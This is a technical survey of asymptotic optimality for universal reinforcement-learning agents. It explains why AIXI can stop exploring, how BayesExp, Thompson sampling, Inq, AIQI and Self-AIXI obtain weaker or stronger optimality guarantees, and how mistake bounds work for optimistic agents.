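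Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. In the example, however, the agent stops even though its chance of missing out on a doubled reward may be as high as 1 in 129.

### Orseau's theorem

A result for a small class of environments need not hold for AIXI, because its mixture contains many other hypotheses that might give it a reason to keep exploring. Orseau (2013), in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, extended his 2010 result on AIXI's failure. Leike gives a short proof using an environment μ in which exploring loses more and more reward over time.

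In μ, the safe action always gives reward 1/2. If the agent takes the other action at step t, it gets reward 0 until only a share 1/t of the discounted weight remains, then returns to the starting position. With a discount factor of 0.99, this penalty lasts about 690 steps if it starts at step 1,000 and about 1,375 if it starts at step one million.

Suppose that AIXI, with some universal prior, takes the costly action infinitely often in μ. The contradiction follows in three steps.

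1. Whenever AIXI is about to take the costly action at step t, its true value is at most 1/t, because it is about to lose nearly all the reward that counts.
2. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, as on-policy value convergence guarantees. Its own estimate of its value must therefore also approach zero at these moments.
3. The estimate cannot approach zero. AIXI could always choose the safe action forever, which has value 1/2 in μ and at least 0 everywhere else. Since μ is deterministic and has predicted everything correctly, its posterior weight is at least its prior weight w(μ). The best value in the mixture is therefore never below w(μ)/2.

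AIXI therefore takes the action that gives up reward only finitely often. For example, if w(μ) is 0.001, AIXI's estimate is always at least 0.0005. At step 10,000, the action's true value would be at most 0.0001, so AIXI would have to overestimate it by at least 0.0004 to take the action, and errors that large eventually stop.

Let T be a step from which AIXI takes only the safe action in μ. Define a second environment ν that behaves like μ up to T, after which the other action always gives reward 1. AIXI sees the same history in ν as in μ, so it keeps taking the safe action and gets 1/2 when it could get 1. The environment ν is computable even though AIXI is not, because the program for ν only has to store T.

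The shortfall is 1/2 at every step after T, so AIXI fails all four versions of asymptotic optimality unless the tolerance ε is at least 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter report that Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal. They call its failure somewhat surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. Leike calls the phenomenon the "good enough effect", a name taken from Orseau.

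*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes AIXI's failure to an unfortunate choice of prior. This is true of the dogmatic prior but too narrow for Orseau's theorem, which covers every universal prior. The prior still matters in Orseau's theorem, because the environment in which AIXI fails depends on T, and T depends on the prior. With a reasonable prior, T might be very large.

### AIXI lacks data, not the ability to learn

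AIXI would do well if something else made it explore enough. Hutter proved a result of this kind, the self-optimising theorem, in 2002. Suppose that an exploring policy generates the history in μ and that, for some sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, the shortfall of πₜ at step t goes to zero along this history in every environment of the class. Then the shortfall AIXI would have if it took over at step t also goes to zero.

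Like Hutter's lemma on scaled regret, the proof compares weighted averages, but it uses posterior weights. The average shortfall of πₜ goes to zero, and with probability 1 the posterior weight of the true environment stays bounded away from zero. AIXI's shortfall in that environment must therefore also go to zero.

Leike explains why an agent can't solve this by exploring up to some step and then switching to AIXI's policy for good. The agent should switch once AIXI's value is close enough to the optimum, but it cannot check this without knowing the true environment.

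### Why no deterministic policy is strongly optimal

A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

The proof starts again from the environment μ, where up gives 1/2 and down gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight. If a policy is about to play down 29 times in a row, its value is at most 0.5 · 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.374, so its shortfall is at least 0.126. A strongly optimal policy can have such a shortfall only finitely often, so from some step T on, it never plays down 29 times in a row in μ.

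A second environment differs from μ only after T, when the 29th consecutive down and every later down give reward 1. The policy sees the same history as in μ, so it never reaches the 29th down and its value is at most 1/2. A policy that always plays down has a value of at least 0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.755 from any step after T. The first policy therefore falls short of the optimal value by more than 1/4 at every step after T.

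Occasionally taking the action "down" once would reveal nothing about the hidden reward. To learn whether another course of action is better, the agent may have to follow it for a substantial part of its effective horizon, and it has to do so repeatedly because the better reward could appear at any time. For a deterministic policy, each such test produces a large shortfall that does not shrink over time.

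A computable deterministic policy cannot even be weakly optimal. An environment can run the policy's program, predict its next action and give reward 1 only if the policy takes a different action. The policy then has value 0 at every step, while the optimal value is 1. This argument does not apply to AIXI, because no program can predict its actions exactly.

### How the discount function decides weak optimality

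Weak optimality allows infinitely many tests that lose reward, as long as the fraction of the agent's time spent on them tends to zero. Whether this is possible depends on how fast the effective horizon grows.

With a fixed discount factor, the average loss from long tests eventually becomes small. For this case, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is weakly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The agent has a numbered list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that agrees with its whole history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it also starts a burst of exploration that lasts log t steps, during which it chooses its actions by tossing a fair coin.

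The agent changes its model only finitely many times, because the true environment is on the list and is never refuted. Suppose the final model is wrong in a way that keeps the average shortfall from going to zero. Then, for some fixed h, infinitely many bursts of random actions start when h steps of optimal play would refute the model. Once bursts last at least h steps, each of these has a probability of about 2^−h of matching the optimal actions. With probability 1, one of them eventually does and refutes the model, so the model could not have been final.

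With natural logarithms, the agent spends about 95 of its first million steps on bursts, in expectation. The order of the list plays the role of a prior here, and the theorem holds for any order.

The theorem gives no useful time bound. Suppose the agent's current model implies that a lock never opens, but a particular sequence of 20 binary actions would open it. The agent needs roughly a million exploration bursts to find the sequence by chance. Since it starts only about ln t bursts in t steps, this takes on the order of e^1,000,000 steps.

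With the weights γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), no deterministic policy can achieve even weak optimality. Half of the weight remaining at step t lies in the next t steps, so a test that covers this half doubles the number of steps the agent has taken. Suppose up gives reward 1/2 and down gives 1/4. If the agent tests down from step t to step 2t, its shortfall is at least 1/16 during the first half of the test. That half makes up a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so its average shortfall over those steps is at least 1/64. A weakly optimal policy can therefore run only finitely many such tests. After the last one, the environment can change so that another test of this length makes every later down give reward 1. The policy never runs that test, so its shortfall stays at about 1/8 or more.

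Leike reports later work by Lattimore showing that BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to a Bayes-optimal policy, is weakly optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than in proportion to the agent's age. Otherwise, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. The table gives the number of steps that carry 90 percent of the remaining weight for an agent at step one million.

| Discount weights | 90 percent horizon | Weakly optimal deterministic policy |
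|---|---|---|
| γₜ = 0.99ᵗ | 230 steps | exists |
| γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t | about 4,600 steps | exists |
| γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) | 9 million steps | does not exist |

A growing horizon is thus a disadvantage in the class of all computable environments, although it helps a Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes. Exploring an ergodic process to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, but the tests needed in the larger class can get longer as the horizon grows.

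Optimality in mean is less sensitive to long tests. Suppose that at each step 2^i the agent starts a test with probability 1/i, playing down until step 2^(i+1). With probability 1 it runs infinitely many of these tests, and each one raises its average shortfall substantially. But the probability that a test is under way at step t goes to zero as t grows, and so does the expected shortfall in the environment where down gives 1/4.

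### Why later papers could prove strong optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal. They summarise this as a result about all agents, but their paper defines a policy as a function from histories to actions, so, as Leike stresses, the theorem covers only deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves that Inq, an agent that chooses at random when to explore, is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including probabilistic ones, provided that its horizon is bounded.

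One step of the proof fails for randomised policies. A deterministic policy that is about to play down 29 times in a row already has a low value before the first down, but a randomised policy can complete the same sequence without ever having had a low value. Suppose it plays down with probability t^(−1/29) at step t, independently of its earlier actions. The chance of 29 downs in a row is then about 1/t, so with probability 1 it completes such a sequence infinitely often and would discover the hidden reward. But its shortfall in μ is at most half the current probability of playing down, which goes to zero. This is true even after 28 downs in a row, because the next action will probably not be down.

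This policy is extremely slow. At step one million it still plays down about 62 percent of the time, and that probability does not fall to 10 percent until step 10²⁹. The policy also shows why a bounded horizon helps. If the necessary sequences grow in proportion to the agent's age while the probability of each exploratory action goes to zero, the agent will complete only finitely many of these sequences.

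Strong optimality up to ε is easier because the agent can keep exploring at a constant rate. *A Model-Free Universal AI* notes that the 2011 theorem rules out this weaker guarantee for deterministic policies whenever ε is below 1/4. Its agent, AIQI, takes a random action with a small fixed probability at every step. For any positive ε, its designer can choose settings that make the guarantee hold under the grain-of-truth condition.

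AIXI cannot escape in the same way, because a Bayes-optimal agent may randomize only between actions that tie for the highest value under its mixture. Once exploration has a lower expected value than the safe action, AIXI has to give it probability zero.

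## Which agents become optimal in the limit under every prior?

Unlike AIXI, several other agents with a universal prior sometimes explore even when exploring has a lower expected reward under their own mixture, and they become optimal in the limit. How each agent decides when to explore largely determines which version of optimality it reaches.

### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore introduced BayesExp in his 2013 thesis. The agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy when it has little left to learn, and otherwise explores for a whole effective horizon. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its weights, the sum of −w · ln w over all candidate environments. Entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the weight and large when many candidates are plausible. The information gain of an experiment is how much it is expected to lower the entropy.

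At each step t, BayesExp calculates the largest information gain that any policy could achieve and compares it with a threshold εₜ, which falls towards zero over time.

- If the gain is above the threshold, the agent follows the most informative policy for one effective horizon, whatever reward this costs.
- Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action for one step.

The dogmatic prior for the slot machine, reduced to two candidate environments, shows how BayesExp differs from AIXI. In the true environment μ, with weight 1/11, arm A pays 0.3 and arm B pays 0.9. In the false environment ν, with weight 10/11, arm A pays 0.3, but a single pull of B ends all reward. AIXI never pulls B. One pull would reveal which environment is true, so the information gain from pulling B is the entropy of the two weights, about 0.305. With the threshold εₜ = 1/√t, BayesExp pulls B at step 11. If μ had a weight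 of one in a million, the gain would be about 0.000015, and BayesExp would pull B at about step 4.6 billion.

Aslanides and colleagues describe a tile that emits random percepts from a large alphabet. Each percept is improbable, so an agent that seeks improbable percepts stays there forever. BayesExp seeks information instead, and once it knows that the tile is random, further percepts do not change its weights, so the tile offers no information gain.

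The argument for Lattimore's theorem that BayesExp is weakly optimal, which John Aslanides restates in his thesis *AIXIjs* (2017), has two parts.

The first part shows that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Averaged over the prior, the total information an agent can gain in its life is at most the entropy of its initial weights. Each exploration phase has an expected gain above the current threshold, so this bound limits the number of phases. If the threshold falls slowly enough, the phases take up a shrinking fraction of all steps.

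The second part concerns the remaining steps, when no policy has an information gain above the threshold. The gain of a policy equals the weighted average, over all candidates, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the candidate's predictions and the mixture's. The true environment contributes one term to this average, and no term is negative. For every policy, therefore,

w(μ | h) · (divergence between μ and ξ under that policy) ≤ εₜ.

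With probability 1, the weight of μ stays above some positive number, so the divergence must go to zero along with the threshold. The mixture then correctly predicts the consequences of all policies, including those the agent never follows. The policy that is best in the mixture is therefore also nearly best in μ.

The argument requires a prior with finite entropy, and the standard weights 2^−K(ν) have infinite entropy. Cohen and colleagues, whose agent Inq relies on the same argument, use weights proportional to 2^−(1+δ)K(ν) for some δ > 0, which decrease slightly faster. Requiring finite entropy excludes some universal priors but not the harmful ones, since a dogmatic prior can also have finite entropy.

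BayesExp can take extremely long to find a better action. In the earlier example, "down" becomes the better action in environment νₖ from step k on. Suppose that BayesExp last tested "down" at step 7, when the remaining νₖ have a posterior probability of 1/129. A late test would yield about 0.045 of information, so with the threshold 1/√t the agent explores again at about step 490. This exploration phase lasts about 310 steps and rules out every νₖ up to roughly k = 800. If ν₁₀₀₀ is the true environment, BayesExp is still weakly optimal in it, but the remaining candidates are so improbable after this phase that the next one begins only after more than 10⁴⁰⁰ steps.

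### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a simpler method for bandit problems in 1933. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts as if that environment were the true one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to any countable class of environments. Its agent follows the drawn environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, then draws again from the updated posterior.

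In the two-candidate slot machine, both candidates predict the same rewards from arm A, so the weights do not change while the agent pulls A. Each draw therefore selects μ with the same probability p, and the agent needs 1/p draws on average to select it. The agent then pulls B, receives 0.9 and rules out ν permanently.

If μ has weight p = 1/11, Thompson sampling needs 11 draws on average to select it, the first ten of which fail. If each draw lasts 459 steps, the effective horizon for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent pulls arm A for about 4,590 steps and loses about 2,750 in total reward. If p is one in a million, it pulls A for about 459 million steps. AIXI with the same weight on μ never pulls B, because A always has the higher expected value when averaged over the two candidates. Thompson sampling acts on each candidate in proportion to its weight, so a dogmatic prior only delays the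 test of B.

If ν is the true environment, the same procedure eventually draws μ, so the agent pulls B and gets reward 0 forever. Its shortfall is then zero, as it is behind the door to hell, because no policy could do better from that point. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since any of them might lead to high reward.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment of the class, for every prior that gives the true environment positive weight. The proof requires neither finite entropy nor a limit on the growth of the horizon. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had earlier proposed drawing a new environment at every step, but they proved convergence only for finite classes and under two strong assumptions.

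The proof turns on-policy convergence, which was of little help to AIXI, into an advantage.

1. With probability 1, all posterior weights converge, and the weight of μ does not go to zero. After a long time, a finite set of candidates holds almost all the weight.
2. The agent's predictions about its own behaviour become accurate, so these candidates must almost agree on what will happen when the agent continues to act as it does.
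3. The agent's behaviour includes the optimal policy of each surviving candidate, because it keeps drawing each of them. If a candidate's weight stays above w, the agent draws it twice in a row with probability at least w². Two draws are necessary because a horizon that starts in the middle of one draw runs on into the next. Any disagreement about that candidate's optimal policy would therefore cause a disagreement at least w² times as large about the agent's own behaviour. Since the second kind goes to zero, so does the first.
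4. Let ρ be the drawn environment. The best policy for μ has almost the same value in ρ as in μ. The best policy for ρ does at least as well in ρ, and it also has almost the same value in μ as in ρ. It is therefore nearly optimal in μ.

The agent need not identify the true environment. It only has to rule out candidates whose optimal policies would do badly in μ.

Leike and colleagues also prove that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. It fails in the same way as the earlier agent that plays "down" twice in each test. In their example, a better reward may become available after two exploratory moves. The agent infinitely often draws a candidate in which the better reward is already available, and after the first move it is committed to the second. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically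 Optimal Agent* and Cohen and colleagues both describe it as weakly optimal, but the 2016 theorem they cite concerns optimality in mean, which does not imply weak optimality.

Exploration of this kind can lose a lot of expected reward under the agent's own prior. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bandits, each with 101 arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.995. One of the others gives 1, a different one in each bandit, and the rest give 0. With γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm and loses 0.5 over 100 steps compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 even if it gives up each wrong arm after one pull.

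The loss can also be small, because the mixture ξ can be a member of the agent's class. If ξ has a prior weight of 0.99 and the other candidates share the rest in the same proportions as in ξ, the weight of ξ never changes. The agent then follows AIXI's policy on 99 percent of its draws. The other draws provide the exploration that AIXI does not do on its own, so AIXI's policy also becomes nearly optimal in the end.

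### Inq

BayesExp and Thompson sampling both commit to a policy for a whole horizon, which causes the occasional large shortfalls that strong optimality rules out. The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) avoids this by deciding at every step whether to explore.

Inq considers expeditions of every length. An expedition of m steps is a plan for the next m actions, depending on what the agent observes, that has the highest expected information gain G. At each step the agent could start a new expedition of length m or continue one that began up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the action that a given expedition prescribes with probability

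min(1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G),

where η is a positive constant. Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. There are m expeditions of each length, so together they have a probability of at most 1/(m(m + 1)). The sum of these limits over all lengths is 1.

In the two-candidate slot machine, one pull of B has an information gain of about 0.305. With η = 1, Inq therefore pulls B with probability at least 30 percent at every step until it learns the truth. If μ has a weight of one in a million, this probability is at least 0.000015, and the expected wait is at most about 67,000 steps. The wait is much shorter than for the other two agents because Inq needs only a one-step expedition for each attempt, rather than a whole horizon.

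The agent rarely completes long expeditions, because it has to choose an expedition of m steps independently m times. For a three-step expedition, the probability of choosing it is at most 1/36 at each step, so the agent completes it at most once in 46,656 attempts. For ten steps, the limit is 1/1,100 per step, or about one success in 10³⁰ attempts. The true chance can be higher if other expeditions prescribe the same actions. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because if an agent had to finish every long expedition, its value would drop infinitely often.

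The theorem that Inq is strongly optimal requires a prior with finite entropy and a bounded horizon. Finite entropy limits the total information the agent can expect to gain. Let ρ be the probability of starting a given m-step expedition, and G the expected information gain from completing it. The agent completes the expedition with probability about ρᵐ, so the expected sum of ρᵐ · G over its life is finite. Since ρ is at most η · G, the expected sum of ρᵐ⁺¹ is finite too, and ρ must go to zero. This can happen only if G goes to zero. The mixture then predicts the results of all m-step plans correctly, for every m. With a bounded horizon, some fixed m covers nearly all the reward that counts, so the Bayes-optimal policy becomes nearly optimal. Inq's total probability of exploring also goes to zero, so it almost always follows that policy.

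The proof gives an explicit limit on exploration. For expeditions of length m, the expected sum of ρᵐ⁺¹ over all steps is at most

m · η · (entropy of the prior)/w(μ).

If the entropy is 10, w(μ) is 0.001 and η is 1, the probability of starting a one-step expedition exceeds 0.1 on at most a million steps on average. For long expeditions, the exponent makes this bound so large that it is almost meaningless. The bound is not a weight bound as defined earlier, because it limits exploration instead of lost reward and depends on the whole prior through the entropy.

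If the horizon grows without limit, the agent may never predict accurately over the whole horizon, because its predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps but the number it needs to predict keeps increasing. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would fail in this case and, more tentatively, that every agent would. They also note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, even if it randomizes its actions.

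### AIQI

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, describes AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that predicts only how much reward it will receive after each possible action. Unlike the agents above, AIQI does not maintain a mixture of environments or calculate an optimal policy from one.

AIQI predicts its return, the discounted sum of its next H rewards. It rounds the return down to a multiple of 1/M so that only finitely many values are possible. Its predictor is a Bayesian mixture over rules for predicting returns, rather than over environments. At each step, AIQI calculates the expected return for every action. It takes the action with the highest expected return with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise picks an action at random.

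The agent does not know a return until H steps have passed, so it uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H, and each one records a return only every N steps. For example, with H = 3 and N = 5, the predictor used at step 20 has recorded the returns for steps 15, 10 and 5. The return for step 15 needs the rewards from steps 15 to 17, which the agent already has.

If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the following settings are sufficient to make AIQI strongly optimal up to ε:

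- The agent acts at random with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.
- It rounds returns to multiples of 1/10,000 or less.
- It predicts returns over 917 steps.
- The period N is at least 1,307 steps.

The theorem applies to geometric discounting and to discount functions that fall at least as quickly, so the horizon is again bounded.

The proof begins with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which implies that the predictor's forecasts converge along the agent's actual history. Because the agent takes every action with a fixed positive probability, every short sequence of actions remains possible, so the forecasts also become accurate for sequences the agent would not normally choose. AIQI can then approximate the value of taking any action and continuing with its own policy. Except for rare random actions, it picks the action with the highest estimated value, so changing a single action could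 not improve its value much. The same is true at each of the next few hundred steps, whatever the agent does until then. These small possible improvements add up to little, and rewards after those steps are heavily discounted, so no other policy is much better.

Exploring at a fixed rate helps when the prior is bad. With two actions and τ = 0.0001, AIQI takes at most 20,000 steps on average to pull arm B of the slot machine, however strongly its prior favours A. The prior still affects how long the predictor takes to learn from these pulls. With the settings above, the bound in the proof applies only once the predictor's error falls below about 10^−1,680.

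*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* claimed that exploration strategies simpler than these information-based ones succeed only in a much more restricted set of environments. AIQI explores in one of the simplest possible ways and succeeds in general environments. However, it has a permanent shortfall of up to ε because it never stops acting at random.

Kim and Lee also show that if a policy is strongly optimal up to ε in every environment of a class, then in the limit it is within ε of Bayes-optimal for any mixture over that class. Such a policy therefore falls at most ε short of optimal in the long run, even by AIXI's standard of Bayes-optimality.

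### The grain of truth and reflective oracles

AIXI's predictions converge if its class contains the true environment. AIQI needs a different condition, because its returns depend on its own future actions as well as on the environment. Its grain-of-truth condition is that its class of return-predictors contains the one that correctly describes AIQI's own returns in the true environment.

AIQI's predictor is a mixture over a class of predictors that must contain the correct description of the returns. This condition is circular because the returns depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on the predictor and therefore on the class. The class of all computable predictors is not enough, because neither a mixture over it nor a policy that uses that mixture is computable.

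Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, offer a solution. Such an oracle is a hypothetical device that reports whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above a given number. The program may use random numbers and consult the same oracle. If the probability exactly equals the given number, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong, because a yes would make the program output 0 and a no would make it output 1. If the oracle instead answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that threshold the oracle may answer at random.

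Kim and Lee's class contains every return-predictor whose probabilities a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can estimate. Such programs can then also estimate AIQI's own policy and its returns in any environment they can estimate, so the class contains the correct predictor. This only works if AIQI can break ties at random, which the oracle must also be able to do for the same reason. Ordinary computable environments are included, since a program does not have to use the oracle.

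The solution also covers environments that contain other agents of the same kind, which AIXI's environment class excludes. Each AIQI agent treats the others as part of its environment. If every agent's predictor has a grain of truth, each agent's policy eventually comes within ε of the best response to the others, so together the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

### Self-AIXI and learning from another policy

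Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an intermediate design. It keeps a mixture of environments but adds a mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It estimates the value of an action by simulating what will happen if it takes that action and then behaves as predicted. Like AIQI, it does not search for the best plan.

In 2025, Cole Wyeth pointed out that the original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* adds random actions at a fixed rate and proves optimality up to ε without those assumptions. The new proof still requires the environment to be in the mixture of environments and the agent's own policy to be in the mixture of policies. The tolerance ε depends on the rate of random actions.

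By Hutter's self-optimising theorem, AIXI can take over from another policy and act well whenever some sequence of policies could do so from the same data. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, which learns from its own returns, need not have this property.

The counterexample uses short episodes. For example, an episode could have three steps, with several actions available at each step, one of which is a. At the end, the agent gets reward 1 if it chose a all three times, 0 if it started with a but later chose another action, and 0.2 if it started with anything else. If the policy that produced the data completes the sequence in only 10 percent of the episodes that it starts with a, those episodes give an average reward of 0.1, while all others give 0.2. AIQI learns these averages correctly and concludes that starting with a is worse, whereas AIXI learns the reward rule and chooses a three times.

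This is consistent with the theorem about AIQI's optimality, which assumes that AIQI itself has been acting from the start. In that case, its random actions occasionally lead it to the last step of the sequence, where it learns to choose a. Starting with a then becomes more valuable because its later choices have improved.

### Experiments in small worlds

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues compared approximations of several of these agents in gridworlds, which are small mazes of square tiles. In the main experiments, a maze had 10 × 10 tiles, including a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. Walking over an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. The agent could only see which adjacent tiles were walls, so the dispenser looked like an empty tile. The agent knew the maze's layout but not where the dispenser was, and its prior gave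 all 100 positions equal weight.

The agents planned only six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures per decision. Over 50 runs, Thompson sampling had a lower average reward and a higher variance than the Bayes-optimal agent. It drew a position, walked there and waited until its planning horizon had passed. If the position was more than six steps away, its planner found no reward, so it did nothing useful. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and planned ten steps ahead, the gap narrowed, because Thompson sampling has to plan for only one environment at a time.

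In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used the same software and settings to compare Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. All three did about equally well in 10 × 10 mazes, but in 20 × 20 mazes Thompson sampling did worse than Inq and BayesExp, which again did about equally well. The researchers attribute this to positions beyond the planning horizon, which are more common in a larger maze.

These results do not conflict with the theorems, because the experiments hardly test them. The mazes have no traps, the class is small and the prior is uniform, so AIXI's theoretical weaknesses have little effect. Once an agent finds the only dispenser, it knows the true environment. The experiments therefore mainly measure how quickly an agent with a short planning horizon searches a maze. The 2017 paper does include one example of AIXI's problem, in which the Bayes-optimal agent settled for an inferior dispenser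 and never found the best one in a 20 × 20 maze with several dispensers and a broader class of models.

Kim and Lee tested AIQI on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a 4 × 4 grid. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures. Both programs predicted by averaging over many models with limited memory. Over eight runs per task, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time, since it did not have to plan. It also took up to 100,000 steps, while MC-AIXI-CTW took up to 10,000. MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computing time.

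The experiments used settings far from those in the theorem. The period N equaled H, without the extra steps that the proof requires. In two of the three tasks, AIQI distinguished only nine levels of return, but the theorem requires at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)), which is more than ten for any tolerance ε below 1. The experiments show that predicting returns can save computing time, but they are not evidence for or against the guarantee.

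The table compares the guarantees and the ways in which the prior still affects how long each agent takes.

| Agent | Guarantee in the limit | Main assumptions | What remains of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Weak optimality | Prior of finite entropy; horizon grows more slowly than age | Exploration waits until the threshold falls below the information gain, which is tiny if the prior gives the better environments little weight |
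| Thompson sampling | Optimality in mean | True environment has positive weight | About 1/p draws of one horizon each, if environments with posterior weight p would lead to the necessary test |
| Inq | Strong optimality | Prior of finite entropy; bounded horizon | Low information gain makes exploration rare; the limit on total exploration grows with 1/w(μ) |
| AIQI | Strong optimality up to ε | Grain of truth for its own returns; bounded horizon | Random tests do not depend on the prior, but the time needed to learn from them does |
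| Self-AIXI with random actions | Strong optimality up to ε | Grain of truth for the environment and its own policy; bounded horizon | The time needed to learn both the environment and its own policy |

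## Can the number of mistakes be bounded in advance?

The agents that become optimal in the limit may take arbitrarily long to do so. If the class of candidate environments is finite, however, the number of mistakes can be bounded before the agent starts, and the bound need not depend on a prior.

A mistake here is a step at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best value obtainable from its current history. The sample complexity of an agent is the smallest number Λ such that, in every environment of the class, the agent makes at most Λ mistakes with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ. The definition does not limit when the mistakes happen, so an agent with a sample complexity of 1,000 might make its last mistake after a billion steps.

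As with optimality in the limit, an agent that falls into a trap is counted as making no further mistakes. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that destroys itself and is optimal ever after. In some classes, the agent with the fewest mistakes would go straight to a trap, which Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, regard as a failure of the criterion. Sample complexity therefore measures an agent's mistakes while learning, not the reward it loses.

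### Optimism in deterministic environments

Suppose the agent has a list of N deterministic environments that includes the true one. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent assigns no weights to these environments. It chooses the environment and policy that together have the highest value and follows that policy until an observation or reward contradicts the environment. It then removes all contradicted environments from the list and chooses again.

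For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 plays a slot machine with three arms. Arm A always pays 0.5, and the agent has three hypotheses about the other two arms.

| Hypothesis | Arm B pays | Arm C pays | Highest value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | 0 for 20 pulls, then 1 | always 0 | 0.82 |
| ν₂ | always 0 | 0 for 50 pulls, then 1 | 0.61 |
| ν₃ | always 0 | always 0 | 0.50 |

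Suppose ν₃ is true. The agent starts with ν₁, which has the highest value, and pulls B. The 21st pull gives a reward of 0 instead of 1, which refutes ν₁. The agent then switches to ν₂ and pulls C 51 times before refuting ν₂ too. After 72 steps without reward, it pulls A forever. With ε = 0.1, the first 50 of these steps are mistakes. The last 22 are not, because by then the agent is close enough to its first pull of A. If ν₂ is true, the agent makes 4 mistakes, and if ν₁ is true, it makes none.

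A Bayes-optimal agent that gave ν₁ and ν₂ a weight of 0.001 each would pull A forever, whichever hypothesis was true.

The general bound has a short proof. Let ℓ be the effective horizon for ε, and suppose that the agent's current hypothesis is not ruled out in the next ℓ steps. The agent then gets exactly the rewards that the hypothesis predicts for those steps, so its true value is at most ε below the predicted value. The predicted value is at least the optimal value in the true environment, because the true environment is still on the list and the agent chose the highest value available. The current step is therefore not a mistake.

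Mistakes can thus occur only during the ℓ steps before a refutation. Since the true environment is never refuted, there are at most N − 1 refutations, and

number of mistakes ≤ (N − 1) · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ).

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this allows about 230 mistakes per refutation, or 460 for the three hypotheses above. This worst-case bound holds in each of the N environments and involves no prior. The agent may keep a false hypothesis forever, but only if it gets the rewards that the hypothesis predicts, which are at least as good as the best it could get in the true environment.

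Optimism is irrational by the usual axioms of decision theory because it does not maximise expected reward under a single prior. Sunehag and Hutter weaken the axiom that an agent that accepts a bet must be willing to reject the opposite bet. Their agent may insist on accepting either side, because it makes one choice at a time and sees the outcome only of the bets it accepts. The weaker axioms lead to a set of probability distributions, and the agent uses the most favourable one for each choice.

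The set can also consist of several universal mixtures built from different machines. Suppose one has a dogmatic prior that predicts punishment for leaving an arm that pays 0.3, while another correctly predicts that the other arm pays 0.9. The optimistic agent follows the second mixture and so discovers that the punishment does not occur. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent becomes optimal in the limit if, from some step on, at least one of its mixtures always has an optimal value no lower than the true optimal value. No finite set of mixtures can meet this condition in every computable environment, because the agent is deterministic and no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all of them.

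### Random rewards

In a stochastic environment, one low reward rarely refutes a hypothesis, so Lattimore and colleagues' agent, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), tests each hypothesis on the total reward it predicts.

At each step, MERL considers the optimal policies of all remaining environments. It finds the policy whose value over the next d steps differs most between two of these environments, where d is about 438 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. If the difference exceeds ε/4, MERL follows that policy for d steps and compares the discounted reward it receives with both predicted values. The true expected value lies between the two, so at least one prediction is wrong by more than ε/8. If no difference exceeds ε/4, MERL takes the optimal action for the first environment on its list, and that action must also be nearly optimal in the true environment.

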